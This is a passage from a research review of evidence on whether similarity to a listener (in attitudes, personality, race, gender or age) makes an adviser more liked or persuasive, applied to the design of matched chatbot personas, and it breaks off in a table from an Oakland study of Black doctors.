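*Perceived, not actual, similarity predicts initial attraction in a live romantic context* (Tidwell, Eastwick and Finkel, 2013) quotes slightly higher values from the same work for the first two rows, 0.59 and 0.21, but the decline is the same. Perceived similarity, by contrast, correlated with liking at 0.39 overall, and the correlation did not weaken with contact. Journals publish positive results more readily than null ones, and when Montoya, Horton and Kirchner corrected for this, the effect of actual similarity in field studies nearly vanished.

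None of these figures is an estimate for demographic matching. Montoya, Horton and Kirchner included only similarity in attitudes and personality, and left out demographic similarity and shared group membership. The 0.47 is therefore not evidence for giving a chatbot the user's race or gender.

Ah Yun's older analysis of 92 effects, all on attitudes, found that similarity raised ratings of strangers participants hadn't met, but not of partners they had talked to. In experiments without a meeting, similar strangers averaged 10.61 on the 14-point scale and dissimilar ones 7.17. In other experiments, participants read a real partner's survey and then talked to the partner for five minutes. Afterwards, similar partners averaged 11.07 and dissimilar partners 11.21. Participants had read their partner's opinions before talking, so not knowing them can't explain why similarity had no effect. Similar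 people scored about the same in both kinds of experiment, while dissimilar people scored about four points higher when they met the participant.

Politeness may explain much of the gain. Strangers choose safe topics and play down their differences. They may even make more of an effort with someone they expect to dislike. In experiments that Ah Yun cites, people who expected an unfriendly partner smiled more than people who expected a friendly one. A chatbot is polite to nearly everyone, so users' liking for a mismatched persona might recover in the same way after a few exchanges.

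Some of the effect returned in longer meetings. The correlation was 0.04 after five minutes and 0.21 after about 30, and Ah Yun suggests that people need time to get past small talk and discover where they disagree. But the comparison rests on only 11 effects, and the meetings differed in more than length. The five-minute pairs were of the same sex, while the best-known half-hour meetings were "Coke dates" between a man and a woman. Tidwell and colleagues point out that in one Coke-date study, the researchers also told the couples whether they had been matched on many attitudes or few. The couples may have been responding to that information, or judging a possible romantic partner by different standards than they would an acquaintance.

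Similarity may have mattered when friends and couples chose each other, even though its correlation with liking in existing relationships is near zero. People in those relationships have usually dropped the people they disagreed with most, which leaves less variation in similarity and lowers the correlation. Theodore Newcomb's 1961 study, which Ah Yun describes, partly avoided this problem by bringing housemates together and following them over time. Shared attitudes did not predict who liked whom at first, but did later. Most users spend minutes rather than months with an adviser, so the short interactions are the closer comparison.

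### Speed-dating and the feeling of having a lot in common

Speed-dating lets researchers observe many real first meetings without telling anyone who is similar to whom. Tidwell and colleagues had 187 American students fill out a questionnaire about themselves and then go on four-minute dates with 11 or 12 members of the opposite sex. After each date, the students rated how much they liked their partner. The researchers compared each pair on 26 measures, including self-rated traits, political conservatism, religion, home state and hobbies.

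Tidwell and colleagues adjusted for both people's own scores before testing similarity, because a raw comparison would have been misleading. Nearly everyone likes a charming partner, so charming participants would like charming partners, whom they resemble, even if similarity had no effect. A matching experiment has to separate an agent's general advantage from the effect of the match for the same reason. After this adjustment, actual similarity had an average standardised coefficient of 0.005, which means that a pair one SD more alike liked each other about 0.005 SD more. Only three of the 26 measures reached statistical significance, and two of those showed more liking for people who were different.

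However, students who agreed that they and their partner "seemed to have a lot in common" and had similar personalities also reported liking the partner much more, with a coefficient of 0.75. That figure probably overstates the effect of perceived similarity, because students answered both sets of questions in the same two minutes, and one of the liking questions, whether they and the partner had "a real connection", was close to a question about common ground. When the researchers instead compared students' ratings of themselves with their ratings of the partner, trait by trait, the average coefficient was only 0.05. Students who enjoyed a date may have concluded from this that they and their partner were alike.

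A larger speed-dating study in Münster, Germany, found even less evidence that similarity increases attraction. In the study, 397 single people aged 18 to 28 went on 940 three-minute dates, and researchers compared their personalities on five broad traits, including extraversion and conscientiousness. Similarity on any of these traits did not predict attraction, whether it was measured as actual similarity or as the match between how people saw themselves and how they saw their partner. Men and women both preferred extraverted partners, however extraverted they were themselves. The study had a 97% chance of detecting an effect that explained 4% of the variation in attraction, but it could have missed a smaller one.

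Nobody on these dates was giving advice, and people judge a date and an adviser by different standards. The results still bear on what a chatbot's designer can control. A designer can create actual similarity by giving the chatbot the user's age or home town, but whether the user feels they have a lot in common with it may depend more on how well the conversation goes.

### Sharing a race, religion or income

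Researchers have studied demographic similarity much less, and some of their work suggests that people use demographic traits to guess at attitudes. In *Racial Prejudice, Interpersonal Attraction, and Assumed Dissimilarity of Attitudes*, Byrne and Wong (1962) found that white students high in racial prejudice assumed a Black stranger would disagree with them more than a white stranger would. When the students could read the stranger's attitude survey, their ratings depended mainly on whether the stranger agreed with them, not on the stranger's race. The students rated someone they never met, and people may be more tolerant on paper than in how they act. Still, the result suggests that shared race would matter most before an adviser has said anything of substance.

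Two other findings point towards an effect of background. Byrne and Clore report that the linear law also held for similar and dissimilar economic status, so similarities other than shared attitudes can produce it. Tidwell and colleagues cite a 1975 study in which external qualities such as age and hairstyle predicted initial attraction better than psychological ones, perhaps because they are easier to see. In their own speed-dating study, however, the average coefficient for sharing a religion, a home state, a college subject or hobbies was only 0.017, which was not statistically significant. A second analysis, which separated out how much each student liked people in general and how much others liked them, gave a coefficient of 0.049, which was significant but still small.

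The phantom-other experiments provide little evidence about demographic similarity, because the stranger nearly always matched the participant. In *Different Mediators for the Age, Sex, and Attitude Similarity Effects*, for example, Singh, Ng and colleagues (2008) tested participants aged 7 to 21 but gave each of them a stranger of their own age and sex. Younger participants liked the stranger more than older ones did, and participants of all ages tended to prefer a stranger who agreed with them. Without strangers of another age or sex for comparison, the experiments can't show whether the match affected liking.

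Salas-Schweikart, Hendricks and colleagues studied attitudes toward whole groups in *Similarity-attraction across ethnic, religious, and political groups*. In four online studies published in 2024, they asked about 2,600 Americans to compare themselves with members of another group on seven characteristics, including hard work, trustworthiness and values. They also asked how close a relationship participants would accept with a member of that group, from relative by marriage to fellow citizen. People who saw the other group as more similar wanted less distance from it, with a pooled coefficient of −0.39.

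These studies support demographic matching less than they may seem to. All participants rated a group they did not belong to, so the studies contain no comparison with people of their own race, religion or party. The similarity questions also partly measure approval. Most people think of themselves as trustworthy, so someone who says that Catholics are very different from her in trustworthiness probably thinks they are less trustworthy. That low opinion could itself explain why she would rather not have a Catholic in her family.

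Salas-Schweikart and colleagues also tried to change how much similarity mattered by having some participants read a paragraph that celebrated either group differences or common humanity. This usually had no effect. In the second study, though, the paragraph on common humanity nearly removed the link between perceived similarity and social distance for two of the three ethnic groups. The coefficient went from −0.59 to about −0.11 among Hispanic participants and from −0.46 to about −0.08 among white participants. This effect did not appear with religious or political groups in the later studies, so it may have been due to chance.

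### When similarity matters more

Sharing an opinion affects liking more when the person cares about that opinion, as Montoya and Horton's earlier laboratory analysis indicated for central attitudes. *Understanding When Similarity-Induced Affective Attraction Predicts Willingness to Affiliate* (Philipp-Muller, Wallace and colleagues, 2020) examined both how much people liked someone and what they wanted to do about it. It combined four small studies in which 428 students gave their views on a junk food tax or on drug tests for welfare recipients, then read about someone with a firm position on the same issue. The students also reported how strongly they held their views, including how confident they were and whether the views rested on their values.

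| Strength of the student's own view | Shared view and liking (r) | Liking and willingness to be friends (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (1 SD below average) | 0.22 | 0.16 (not statistically significant) |
| Strong (1 SD above average) | 0.44 | 0.46 |

Students with weakly held views liked the person somewhat more for agreeing, but this liking did little to make them want a friendship. The studies didn't assign similarity at random. Everyone in a given study read about the same person, so similarity depended on each student's own views. But the person opposed the junk food tax in two studies and supported it in another, so it is unlikely that the results merely reflect what supporters or opponents of the tax are like. By analogy, a shared gender or age might matter to users who see that trait as an important part of who they are, and hardly at all to everyone else.

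The proportion of opinions that two people share matters much more than the number. Across 76 effects, Ah Yun found almost no relation between the number of survey items and the strength of the similarity effect (r = 0.05), as Byrne's formula implies. If this carried over to a chatbot, sharing ten traits with the user instead of three would not strengthen the effect, as long as the user noticed the same proportion of differences.

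The effect of agreement on liking also depends on whether anyone can check the opinion. Singh describes a 2017 experiment in which agreement on attitudes raised liking more than agreement on facts did, much as Byrne and two colleagues had found in 1966. Participants felt that agreement on an attitude did more to confirm their view, and this feeling partly explained the extra liking. An adviser on medication doses or tax deadlines should therefore gain less liking from agreeing with the user than an adviser on raising a teenager.

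These studies give no good reason to think that similarity matters more to women than to men. The Münster researchers found no similarity effect in either. When Tidwell and colleagues analysed men and women separately, similarity in home state became significant for both, and the weak effects of shared religion and politics disappeared. The effect of the pair's gender is harder to assess because no experiment compared same-sex with mixed-sex pairs. Phantom others always shared the participant's sex, while speed-daters only met people of the opposite sex. The two bodies of research also differ in whether people met and whether they were looking for romance, and any of these differences could explain why similarity mattered in one and not the other.

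### From liking to behaviour

Even when similarity increases liking, an adviser gains influence only if people act on that liking. Montoya, Kershaw and Prosser (2018), in *A meta-analytic investigation of the relation between interpersonal attraction and enacted behavior*, pooled 309 effects from 5,422 people and found an association of 0.20 between reported liking for a person and behaviour towards them. The scale used is nearly identical to r for values this small, so liking accounts for about 4% of the variation in behaviour.

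Figures for both links can now replace the made-up numbers in the earlier chain. With the overall figure for actual similarity, the product of the two links is 0.47 × 0.20 = 0.094, which corresponds to less than 1% of the variation in behaviour. The last column below shows roughly how many people a researcher would need for an 80% chance of detecting each product.

| Contact | Similarity and liking | Liking and behaviour | Product | People needed |
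|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.108 | 670 |
| Short interaction | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.038 | 5,400 |
| Existing relationship | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.016 | 30,700 |

A conversation with an adviser most resembles the short interaction. In an experiment with equal numbers of matched and mismatched users, a correlation of 0.038 corresponds to a difference of about 0.08 standard deviations. Suppose users move 0.30 of the way towards a mismatched adviser's estimate on average, with a standard deviation of 0.30. With a difference of that size, a matched adviser would move them about 0.32 of the way.

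Some of the assumptions behind this estimate probably make it too high. The figures for liking come from studies of similarity in attitudes and personality, often using strangers who agreed with participants on either nearly everything or almost nothing. Ah Yun found an average correlation of 0.61 in the third of studies with the sharpest contrasts and 0.45 in the third with the mildest. Whether someone shares a single demographic trait is an even milder contrast. The 0.20 is also only an association. People may come to like those they have been friendly towards, so liking may cause less of the behaviour than the figure implies.

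The behaviours, which included smiling, eye contact, laughter and mimicry, are also a poor proxy for following advice, because smiling at someone carries much less risk than changing a pension plan on their advice. However, Montoya and colleagues found that liking was more strongly linked to direct behaviours, such as talking to the person or standing close, and that this link was weaker when people had reason to fear rejection. Users may worry less about rejection by software, so their liking might show more readily in how they treat it.

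Multiplying two averages also assumes that the links don't vary together from person to person, but both were stronger among students with strong views in Philipp-Muller and colleagues' study. This matters little, because if half of a population had the weak-view correlations and half the strong-view ones, the average of the products would be about 0.12, compared with about 0.10 for the product of the averages.

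The largest potential error comes from assuming that similarity affects persuasion only through liking. The calculation leaves out any influence from shared group membership or from the user's beliefs about what the adviser knows. Those beliefs could just as easily make a similar adviser less persuasive as more persuasive.

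## Laboratory experiments on similar human persuaders and advisers

An estimate based on how much people like a persuader misses any other way a shared trait might influence them. Some psychologists avoided this problem by varying how similar a persuader was to the listener and recording whether the listener changed an opinion, a judgement or a purchase. Few of them varied a demographic trait, though, and several of the best-known findings rest on one or two experiments.

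### Similar experience and expertise

In a 1965 experiment by Timothy Brock, salesmen in a shop's paint department tried to persuade 88 customers to switch from the paint they had asked for to a more expensive or cheaper one. Beforehand, the salesman mentioned in passing that he had used either about as much paint as the customer was buying or twenty times as much. Customers were more likely to switch when he said he had used a similar amount, even though the larger amount suggested more experience. This held for both more expensive and cheaper paint, so the appeal of saving money can't fully explain the result.

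The result is weaker evidence that similarity beats expertise than writers often suggest. Someone painting one bedroom could reasonably think that a man who uses far more paint has different needs, so the similar salesman may have seemed better informed about the customer's own job. The salesmen also knew which story they were telling and may have told one of them more warmly. Each of the four combinations of story and price had only about 22 customers, so two people's decisions could change a group's result by nine percentage points.

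Brock's design also could not separate similarity from expertise, because the similar salesman was always the less experienced one. Arch Woodside and William Davenport varied the two separately in 1974. In a music shop, a salesman offered customers a cleaning device for their tape players. He varied whether he appeared to share their taste in music and whether he appeared to know the product well. Both similarity and expertise increased sales, but expertise had the larger effect.

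Wilson and Sherrell (1993), in *Source effects in communication and persuasion research*, pooled experiments that varied some feature of the source. The source explained an average of 9% of the variation in persuasion. Expertise had the largest effect, at 16%, so here too it ranks above similarity. In an experiment with two equal groups, 9% corresponds to a difference of about 0.63 SD and 16% to about 0.87 SD.

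These averages are too high, because Wilson and Sherrell calculated the 9% from studies that reported significant findings. Suppose the true effect of some trait is 0.2 SD, which explains 1% of the variation, and researchers test it with 40 people per group. An observed difference is significant only if it is at least 0.45 SD. Every significant result in the trait's favour would seem to explain at least 5% of the variation, five times the true figure. Small experiments dominate the early work on similarity, so its published effects are probably inflated in the same way.

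### Whether the shared trait bears on the question

Ellen Berscheid showed in 1966 that the amount of similarity between speaker and listener matters less than whether they are similar on the topic being argued. Each participant learned that a speaker shared their values in one area, such as education, and differed from them in another, such as international affairs. The speaker then argued for a position in one of the two areas. Participants moved further towards the speaker's position when the argument was about the area where they shared values than when it was about the other area.

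Every speaker in Berscheid's experiment was similar to the listener in one respect and dissimilar in another, so overall similarity stayed constant. Byrne's formula, which is based on the proportion of things shared, would predict equal liking in both cases and gives no reason to expect a difference in persuasion. However, Berscheid varied values, and someone who shares a listener's values on education will probably agree with them about schools. Her experiment is therefore closer to a test of opinion agreement than of demographic matching.

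In a 1970 review of the early research, Herbert Simons, Nancy Berkowitz and John Moyer found no general rule that similar sources persuade more. They distinguished shared attitudes from shared group membership, and similarities relevant to the issue from irrelevant ones. In their account, a similarity helps when it gives the listener a reason to value what the source offers, and a difference can help for the same reason. For example, a patient usually wants a doctor who knows more about medicine than she does, but she may also want one who grew up speaking her language if she is worried about being misunderstood.

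This account suggests that a designer who matches every user on the same three traits will match many of them on traits irrelevant to their questions.

### Advice about oneself and about other people

In three studies in 2009, Francesca Gino, Jen Shang and Rachel Croson tested whether people give more weight to advice from someone similar. They found that people gave more weight to information from a similar adviser when judging their own behaviour, but more to information from a dissimilar adviser when judging how other people behave. Participants seemed to weigh the information by how much they thought each adviser could tell them. A similar person is a good guide to what they would do themselves, but probably knows little that they don't about what strangers do.

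This resembles Goethals and Nelson's distinction between values and facts but has more direct implications for advice. A landlord who asks an assistant whether she would enjoy managing a second flat might prefer an adviser with her background. If she asks how her tenants will react to a rent increase, she might trust an adviser who resembles the tenants more. Matching the assistant's persona to her could therefore make it more persuasive on the first question but less persuasive on the second.

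The finding needs independent replication more than most. Harvard University revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in papers other than the 2009 one. She denies the misconduct. So few researchers have tested the 2009 result that it shouldn't carry much weight alone.

### Shared birthdays and names

A shared birthday is no evidence that someone's advice is good, so researchers can use it to test whether similarity persuades people even when it carries no useful information. Psychologists call this kind of coincidence an incidental similarity. Jerry Burger and colleagues tested three of them in 2004. In the first experiment, some students came to believe they shared a birthday with another participant, who was actually working for the researchers. This person later asked each student to read an essay and write comments on it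 by the next day. The students who believed they shared a birthday agreed nearly twice as often as the others. In the second experiment, women gave more money to a charity when the person collecting had their first name.

The third experiment is the most relevant to demographic matching. The researchers told students that they shared a fingerprint type with the other participant, and described the type as either rare or common. Sharing a rare type clearly made students more willing to help, while sharing a common one did little. Gender and broad age group are more like the common type, because so many people share them.

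Burger's participants were also doing favours rather than taking advice. Liking someone is a good reason to do them a favour, because they benefit from it. But advice is supposed to benefit the person who takes it, so a user deciding between two mortgages has little reason to choose the worse one out of friendliness.

Large direct replications are hard to find. Guéguen (2012), in *The Effects of Incidental Similarity with a Stranger on Mimicry Behavior*, reused all three coincidences with undergraduates in France, but measured whether they imitated the stranger's behaviour. Mimicry is a sign of rapport, so these experiments extend the idea, but they don't test whether similarity makes people more likely to agree to a request.

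Lan Jiang and three colleagues studied sales, a setting closer to persuasion. According to ScienceBlog's summary of their 2010 paper, most customers responded well to a trivial similarity with a seller, but the benefit disappeared if the seller was rude. The researchers also warned sellers against inventing similarities, since a customer who discovers the pretence may react badly. A chatbot that claims to share the user's birthday or home town is inventing the similarity, unless its makers can show that the claim has a real basis.

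Whether software could persuade users through a coincidental similarity depends on why such similarities persuade people when they come from another person. A Baylor University guide for sales staff attributes the effect to the need to belong. People want lasting relationships, and having something in common by chance makes two people feel closer. If so, a user who doesn't expect a relationship with software should not respond to the similarity.

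The theory of implicit egotism gives more reason to expect that similarity might help an AI adviser persuade. It holds that people have automatic positive associations with themselves, which spread to anything that reminds them of themselves. In an experiment reported in *How do I love thee?* (2004), participants felt more attracted to a person whose code number resembled their own birthday, although the researchers had assigned the numbers arbitrarily. An AI model could have such a number without pretending to be anyone. But the experiment measured attraction and did not involve advice.

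Evidence that implicit egotism affects major decisions is disputed. *How do I love thee?* also includes four studies of records, in which people married others with similar names more often than chance would predict. Uri Simonsohn reexamined such effects in *Spurious?* and argued that other factors could explain them. For instance, members of an ethnic group often share surnames and often marry each other, so their names would match even if nobody cared about letters. Simonsohn accepted the narrower and widely replicated finding that people like the letters in their own names.

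### Messages from the listener's own group

In 1990, Diane Mackie, Leila Worth and Arlene Asuncion tested whether people accept or examine an argument when it comes from a member of their own group. Students read either strong or weak arguments attributed to someone from their own group or from another one. Strong arguments from their own group persuaded the students, but weak ones did not. When the source belonged to the other group, the students hardly changed their views, however strong the arguments were.

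A second experiment varied whether the issue concerned the group. When it did, students again distinguished between strong and weak arguments from one of their own. When it did not, they tended to accept their group's position regardless of the arguments, which is the less thoughtful kind of influence that dual-process theories would predict for a simple cue. This result is hard to reconcile with self-categorisation theory's prediction that a shared group persuades only when the trait that defines it is relevant.

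The first pattern may somewhat reassure designers who want users to follow good advice, because a shared group made students more responsive to good arguments without making them accept bad ones. The second pattern is more worrying, since an assistant that shared a user's group could lead her to accept poor advice on a subject unrelated to the group.

Both patterns come from students who believed that a real member of their group had written the message, so we can infer little from the experiments about how people respond to a source they know is a machine. The experiments also used groups whose members obviously shared a common life. People who share only demographic traits, such as two 45-year-old men who have never met, may not think of themselves as a group.

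### When people have no opinion yet

Researchers have tested credibility far more thoroughly than similarity. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* (2020) describes an experiment in which participants read a made-up article about superfoods, supposedly from the website of either a respected German newspaper or a tabloid. Those who thought it came from the respected newspaper moved further towards its conclusions.

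Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, in *The Effects of Source Credibility* (2010), examined when such differences are largest. They pooled 53 data sets with about 4,500 participants, all from experiments that measured attitudes at least twice after the message. On average, credible sources persuaded people about 0.42 SD more than non-credible ones immediately after the message, and 0.23 SD more about two weeks later. The immediate difference means that credibility explained about 4% of the variation in attitudes, less than half of Wilson and Sherrell's average, though the two reviews covered different experiments.

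The effect depended on whether people already had an opinion. Kumkale and colleagues judged this from the topic, assuming that participants had views on subjects such as abortion, gun control and brushing one's teeth, but not on a fictitious product or on peace talks between two countries they knew little about. The table shows the advantage of a credible source in SD units.

| Participants | Straight after the message | At the later test |
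|---|---|---|
| No opinion, low or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No opinion, high knowledge | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Existing opinion, low or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Existing opinion, high knowledge | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Knowledge reduced the effect of credibility only among people without an opinion. Among people who had one, the difference between 0.33 and 0.24 could easily be chance. People seem to use whatever basis for judgement they have, and someone who already holds a view has less need to consider who is speaking.

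Many questions people ask an AI adviser fit the first row of the table. A user asking which of two unfamiliar insurance policies to choose, whether a clause in a lease is normal, or how to vote on a bond issue for the local water district probably has no opinion and little knowledge of the subject. By contrast, a retired teacher who has long believed that shares are too risky belongs in the lower half of the table, where the adviser's identity should matter less.

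This applies to similarity only if the shared trait makes the adviser more credible, and even then the effect could be small. Suppose matching raises an adviser's credibility by a tenth of the gap between the less credible source and the more credible one. If persuasion rises in proportion, the gain is 0.075 SD in the first row and 0.024 SD in the last. Researchers would need about 2,800 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the first gain, and about 27,000 for the second. The tenth is an invented figure, but a shared age seems unlikely to add as much credibility as the full gap between a tabloid and a respected newspaper.

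Kumkale and colleagues also left out experiments in which participants did not notice the intended difference in credibility, which makes sense for a study of the effects of perceived credibility. But a designer who adds a matched persona can't exclude the users who fail to notice it, so the average effect on all users will be lower.

The prediction that source cues matter most when little is at stake received less support. Among people with existing opinions, the credible source's advantage was 0.33 SD when the topic affected their immediate interests and 0.31 SD when it didn't. Only two data sets combined high stakes with no existing opinion, which is too few to say much about cases like a patient choosing between unfamiliar treatments.

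Credibility effects also faded quickly where they had been largest. Among people without an opinion who received a message once, the credible source's advantage fell from 0.78 SD to 0.27 SD. When the message came more than once, the advantage started smaller but fell less, from 0.53 SD to 0.37 SD. Messages with no named source lost almost none of their effect, so people were forgetting or discounting the source faster than the content.

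An AI adviser might escape some of this fading because users see its name or face whenever they return. A 1953 experiment in the review, by Herbert Kelman and Carl Hovland, tested the effect of reminding people of the source. The credible source's advantage was 0.35 SD at first. Three weeks later, it was 0.75 SD among people reminded of the source and 0.02 SD among the others. The two groups had only 90 and 96 people, so the 0.75 is imprecise, but the difference between the groups is large.

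A source's effect can vary greatly by topic, even within one experiment. In the data from Hovland and Weiss, the credible source had an advantage of 0.83 SD on atomic submarines and 0.03 SD on the future of cinemas, with 61 people for each topic. A researcher who tests a matched adviser on a single question could therefore find a strong effect or none, depending on the question.

The effect of similarity may also depend on what people already know. Kwan and Wyer study shoppers' familiarity with a product alongside their similarity to the salesperson. They start from the idea that a shopper can see a salesperson as a source of help or as someone to guard against. A shopper who knows little about a product might welcome help from someone similar, while one who needs no help might be quicker to see the friendliness as a tactic. If users of AI advisers reacted the same way, matching would work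 best on newcomers to a subject, who are also the least able to tell when the advice is wrong.

Kumkale and colleagues mention a possible exception to the pattern they describe. People who want a group to accept them may adopt a member's view even when it conflicts with their existing opinions and knowledge. A new recruit might adopt a sergeant's views for this reason. This seems less likely with a chatbot, since there is no group behind its persona for the user to join.

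### Men and women as persuaders

Persuasion researchers have studied gender more than any other demographic trait, but much of their work concerns who is easier to persuade. In 1981, Alice Eagly and Linda Carli pooled well over a hundred experiments and found that women were slightly easier to influence than men, especially under group pressure. The difference was larger in studies by male authors, possibly because they chose topics or settings more familiar to men, and people are easier to influence on subjects they know less about.

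Researchers can detect an effect of gender matching only by comparing how much male and female speakers each persuade men and women, because a general difference between male and female listeners is not evidence of matching.

Carli made that comparison in 1990 and also varied the style of speech. She played 120 people a recording of a man or a woman delivering a persuasive message, either assertively or tentatively (with hedges and disclaimers). Style made no difference to how much the man persuaded people, but the woman influenced women more when she was assertive and men more when she was tentative.

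Some made-up attitude shifts show what this does to a study of matching.

| Speaker | Male listeners | Female listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Man, either style | 8 | 8 |
| Woman, assertive | 4 | 10 |
| Woman, tentative | 8 | 6 |

The matching effect is (8 + 10 − 8 − 4) / 2 = 3 points with the assertive woman and (8 + 6 − 8 − 8) / 2 = −1 point with the tentative woman. Two research teams running the same experiment with different scripts could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether people prefer advice from their own gender, and neither would have measured a general preference for similar people. Much of the difference between their results would come from men's reaction to an assertive woman, which has more to do with status and expectations than with resemblance.

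Carli's well-known result also rests on small groups, with an average of 15 people for each of the eight combinations of speaker gender, speaking style and listener gender. It still gives designers a reason to be careful, because language models hedge a lot, and giving one a female voice combines that style with a female speaker. In Carli's data, this combination persuaded men more than women, so users who shared the voice's gender would have been persuaded less.

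Other experiments changed several traits at once, so the effect of each trait can't be isolated. In *Communicator Attractiveness Versus Similarity In Persuasion*, a doctoral dissertation, female students heard an advertisement from either an attractive African American man or a female student like themselves. The speakers differed in attractiveness, gender and similarity to the listener, and may also have differed in race. The clearest finding was that students liked the product more when the speaker described it as something for everyone than as something for "you", so even the simplest kind of tailoring made the message less effective.

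## Field trials and records of matched human messengers

Researchers have used field trials and business records to check whether canvassers, doctors and bank advisers have more influence on people who share their race, gender or age, and the findings conflict. American canvassers changed voters' attitudes by about the same amount whether or not they shared the voter's race or gender. But Black men in California agreed to many more medical tests after talking to a Black doctor than after talking to a doctor of another race.

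### Canvassers and voters

*Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) combined eight American experiments with 6,139 participants. In six, trained canvassers went door to door and talked with voters about transgender rights, immigration or abortion. In the other two, untrained Democrats and Republicans talked by video, and the researchers measured hostility towards the other party. Canvassers visited randomly assigned voters, and video partners were paired according to who happened to arrive at the same moment, which is close to random.

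Without random pairing, white canvassers might have chosen white neighbourhoods, where people may be harder to persuade on some issues. The canvassing experiments also had control groups, whose members came to the door but did not hear the persuasive message. Broockman and colleagues could therefore compare the message's effect on attitudes in matched pairs with its effect in mismatched pairs.

The canvassing conversations changed attitudes by about 0.10 SD on average. When the canvasser and voter shared a race, the effect was 0.007 SD larger, with a standard error of 0.028 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.05 to 0.06 SD. The upper end of the interval for gender is about 0.05. Broockman and colleagues estimated that matching canvassers to voters would at least double the cost of a visit, so matching would have to add another 0.10 SD to justify the cost. The intervals for race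 and gender exclude a gain that large, but not a small one. Two people counted as matched on age if they were within 15 years of each other, and the interval for age is wider and does not exclude 0.10.

Contrary to this result, 80% of the academics and campaign practitioners in a survey had predicted that canvassers would be more persuasive with voters of their own race. Only 31 people responded, but they included specialists in persuasion and prejudice.

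Most voters in these experiments were white, except in one Florida experiment where about three quarters were not. A racial match usually meant a white canvasser with a white voter, and a mismatch usually meant a canvasser of colour with a white voter. If canvassers of colour were more persuasive in general, that could hide a benefit of matching among white voters. It would also make matching look better among voters of colour, so their results offer a check. For voters of colour, a match changed the effect by −0.013 SD, but the standard error was 0.087, so the true figure could plausibly lie between about −0.18 and 0.16.

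There is also little data on people who match in several ways at once. Broockman and colleagues had too little statistical power to detect a gain of 0.10 SD from matching on race and age, on gender and age, or on all three traits. Only 5% of pairs matched on all three. The estimated gain for those pairs was 0.106 SD, which would double the effect of a conversation, but its standard error was 0.086, so it could easily be chance. A designer who gives a chatbot a matched persona would probably match all three traits, the combination for which these experiments provide the least evidence.

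The video calls reduced partisan hostility by about 0.33 SD on average, and no demographic match significantly changed that effect. But they add little evidence about matching, because they involved only 640 people and the standard error for shared race was 0.173, more than half the average effect.

### HIV prevention and social power

Durantini, Albarracín and colleagues (2006), in *Conceptualizing the Influence of Social Agents of Behavior Change*, found much larger differences in a meta-analysis of 166 HIV-prevention interventions that encouraged condom use. The messengers ranged from doctors and nurses to community leaders and classmates. The table shows how much participants' reported condom use rose, in standard deviations. In control groups, it rose by 0.08.

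| Participants | Shared trait | Similar messenger | Dissimilar messenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly female | Gender | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Mostly male | Gender | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Mostly female | Ethnicity | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Mostly male | Ethnicity | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Mostly 21 or under | Age | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Mostly over 21 | Age | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Part of the apparently strong effect of gender matching among women may reflect a general advantage of female messengers. If women's dissimilar messengers were men and men's were women, the four gender figures form a two-by-two table of messenger and recipient gender. The matching effect is then (0.40 + 0.28 − 0.04 − 0.26) / 2 = 0.19, and the female messengers' general advantage is almost as large, at (0.40 + 0.26 − 0.28 − 0.04) / 2 = 0.17. This split is rough because some of the groups and teams of messengers were mixed.

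Durantini and colleagues explain the pattern by social power. People who lack power have more to gain from someone who can offer knowledge, material help or emotional support, so they should pay more attention to who the messenger is. Women and Black participants should therefore respond more than men and white participants to both expertise and similarity. The results for expertise partly fit this prediction. In mostly Black samples, condom use rose by 0.44 with an expert and 0.12 with a layperson, while in mostly white samples it rose by 0.16 with an expert and 0.20 with a layperson.

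Teenagers also have little power, but expertise made almost no difference among people aged 21 or under (0.07 against 0.05). Durantini and colleagues suggest that teenagers think their peers, rather than professionals, have useful knowledge. That is plausible, but it makes the account harder to refute, because almost any preference can count as a search for resources. The account also doesn't explain why mostly male samples changed more with messengers of another ethnicity. The researchers speculate that men may compete with messengers who resemble them.

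They also tested how a messenger's similarity might affect behaviour. Among women and Black participants, having a similar messenger was associated with a larger change in perceived norms (what participants thought other people wanted them to do), and this change was associated with greater condom use. Attitudes, knowledge and skills did not explain the effect. This is closer to Wood's normative influence than to persuasion by argument.

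The main weakness is that nobody randomly assigned messengers to these groups across the whole set of studies. Researchers who recruited women to lead a programme for women may also have understood the participants better or designed the programme with more care. The differences remained after adjustment by Durantini and colleagues, who accounted for many programme features, such as skills training and whether sessions took place in a clinic, but could not adjust for features that nobody had recorded.

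The figures are less certain than they look for several other reasons. The "similar" category includes messengers who resembled only some of the participants. Only 26 of the 106 groups with usable information on gender had a dissimilar messenger, so the figure of 0.04 for women is based on few groups. In the main analysis, the researchers also assumed that comparable programmes share one true effect. When they let the effect vary, the pattern stayed the same but many results became much less significant. Participants also reported their own condom use, and a woman might answer more frankly, or more agreeably, after a programme led by another woman.

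Other studies that Durantini and colleagues cite are less encouraging. A 1998 study of Black teenagers found that matching the ethnicity of group leaders made no difference to how well the programme worked. An analysis of Project RESPECT, a multi-site trial with 32 counsellors, found no significant link between demographic matching and new sexually transmitted infections. Infections are a better test than reported condom use because participants can misreport condom use to please a counsellor.

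### Black men and Black doctors in Oakland

In *Does Diversity Matter for Health?* (2019), Alsan, Garrick and Graziani assigned the messenger, a doctor, at random. They recruited 1,374 men at barbershops and flea markets around Oakland, California, and offered them a free health check at a clinic set up for the experiment. About half came, and 637 Black men completed the study. Fourteen male doctors staffed the clinic, six of them Black and eight white or Asian American. The doctors knew that the aim was to get more Black men to accept preventive care, but nobody told them that the researchers were studying the effect of their own race.

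Each man first saw his doctor's name and photograph on a tablet and chose which services he wanted. He then met the doctor, who encouraged him to accept every service, and he could change his choices. This design separated the effect of seeing a matched face from that of talking to a matched person.

| Service | Take-up after meeting a non-Black doctor | Difference with a Black doctor's photo (points) | Difference after meeting a Black doctor (points) |
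|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 72% | 3 | 11 |
| Body mass index | 60% | 2 | 16 |
| Diabetes test | 42% | 5 | 20 |
| Cholesterol test | 36% | 1 | 26 |
| Flu vaccination | 18% without payment | −1 | 10 |

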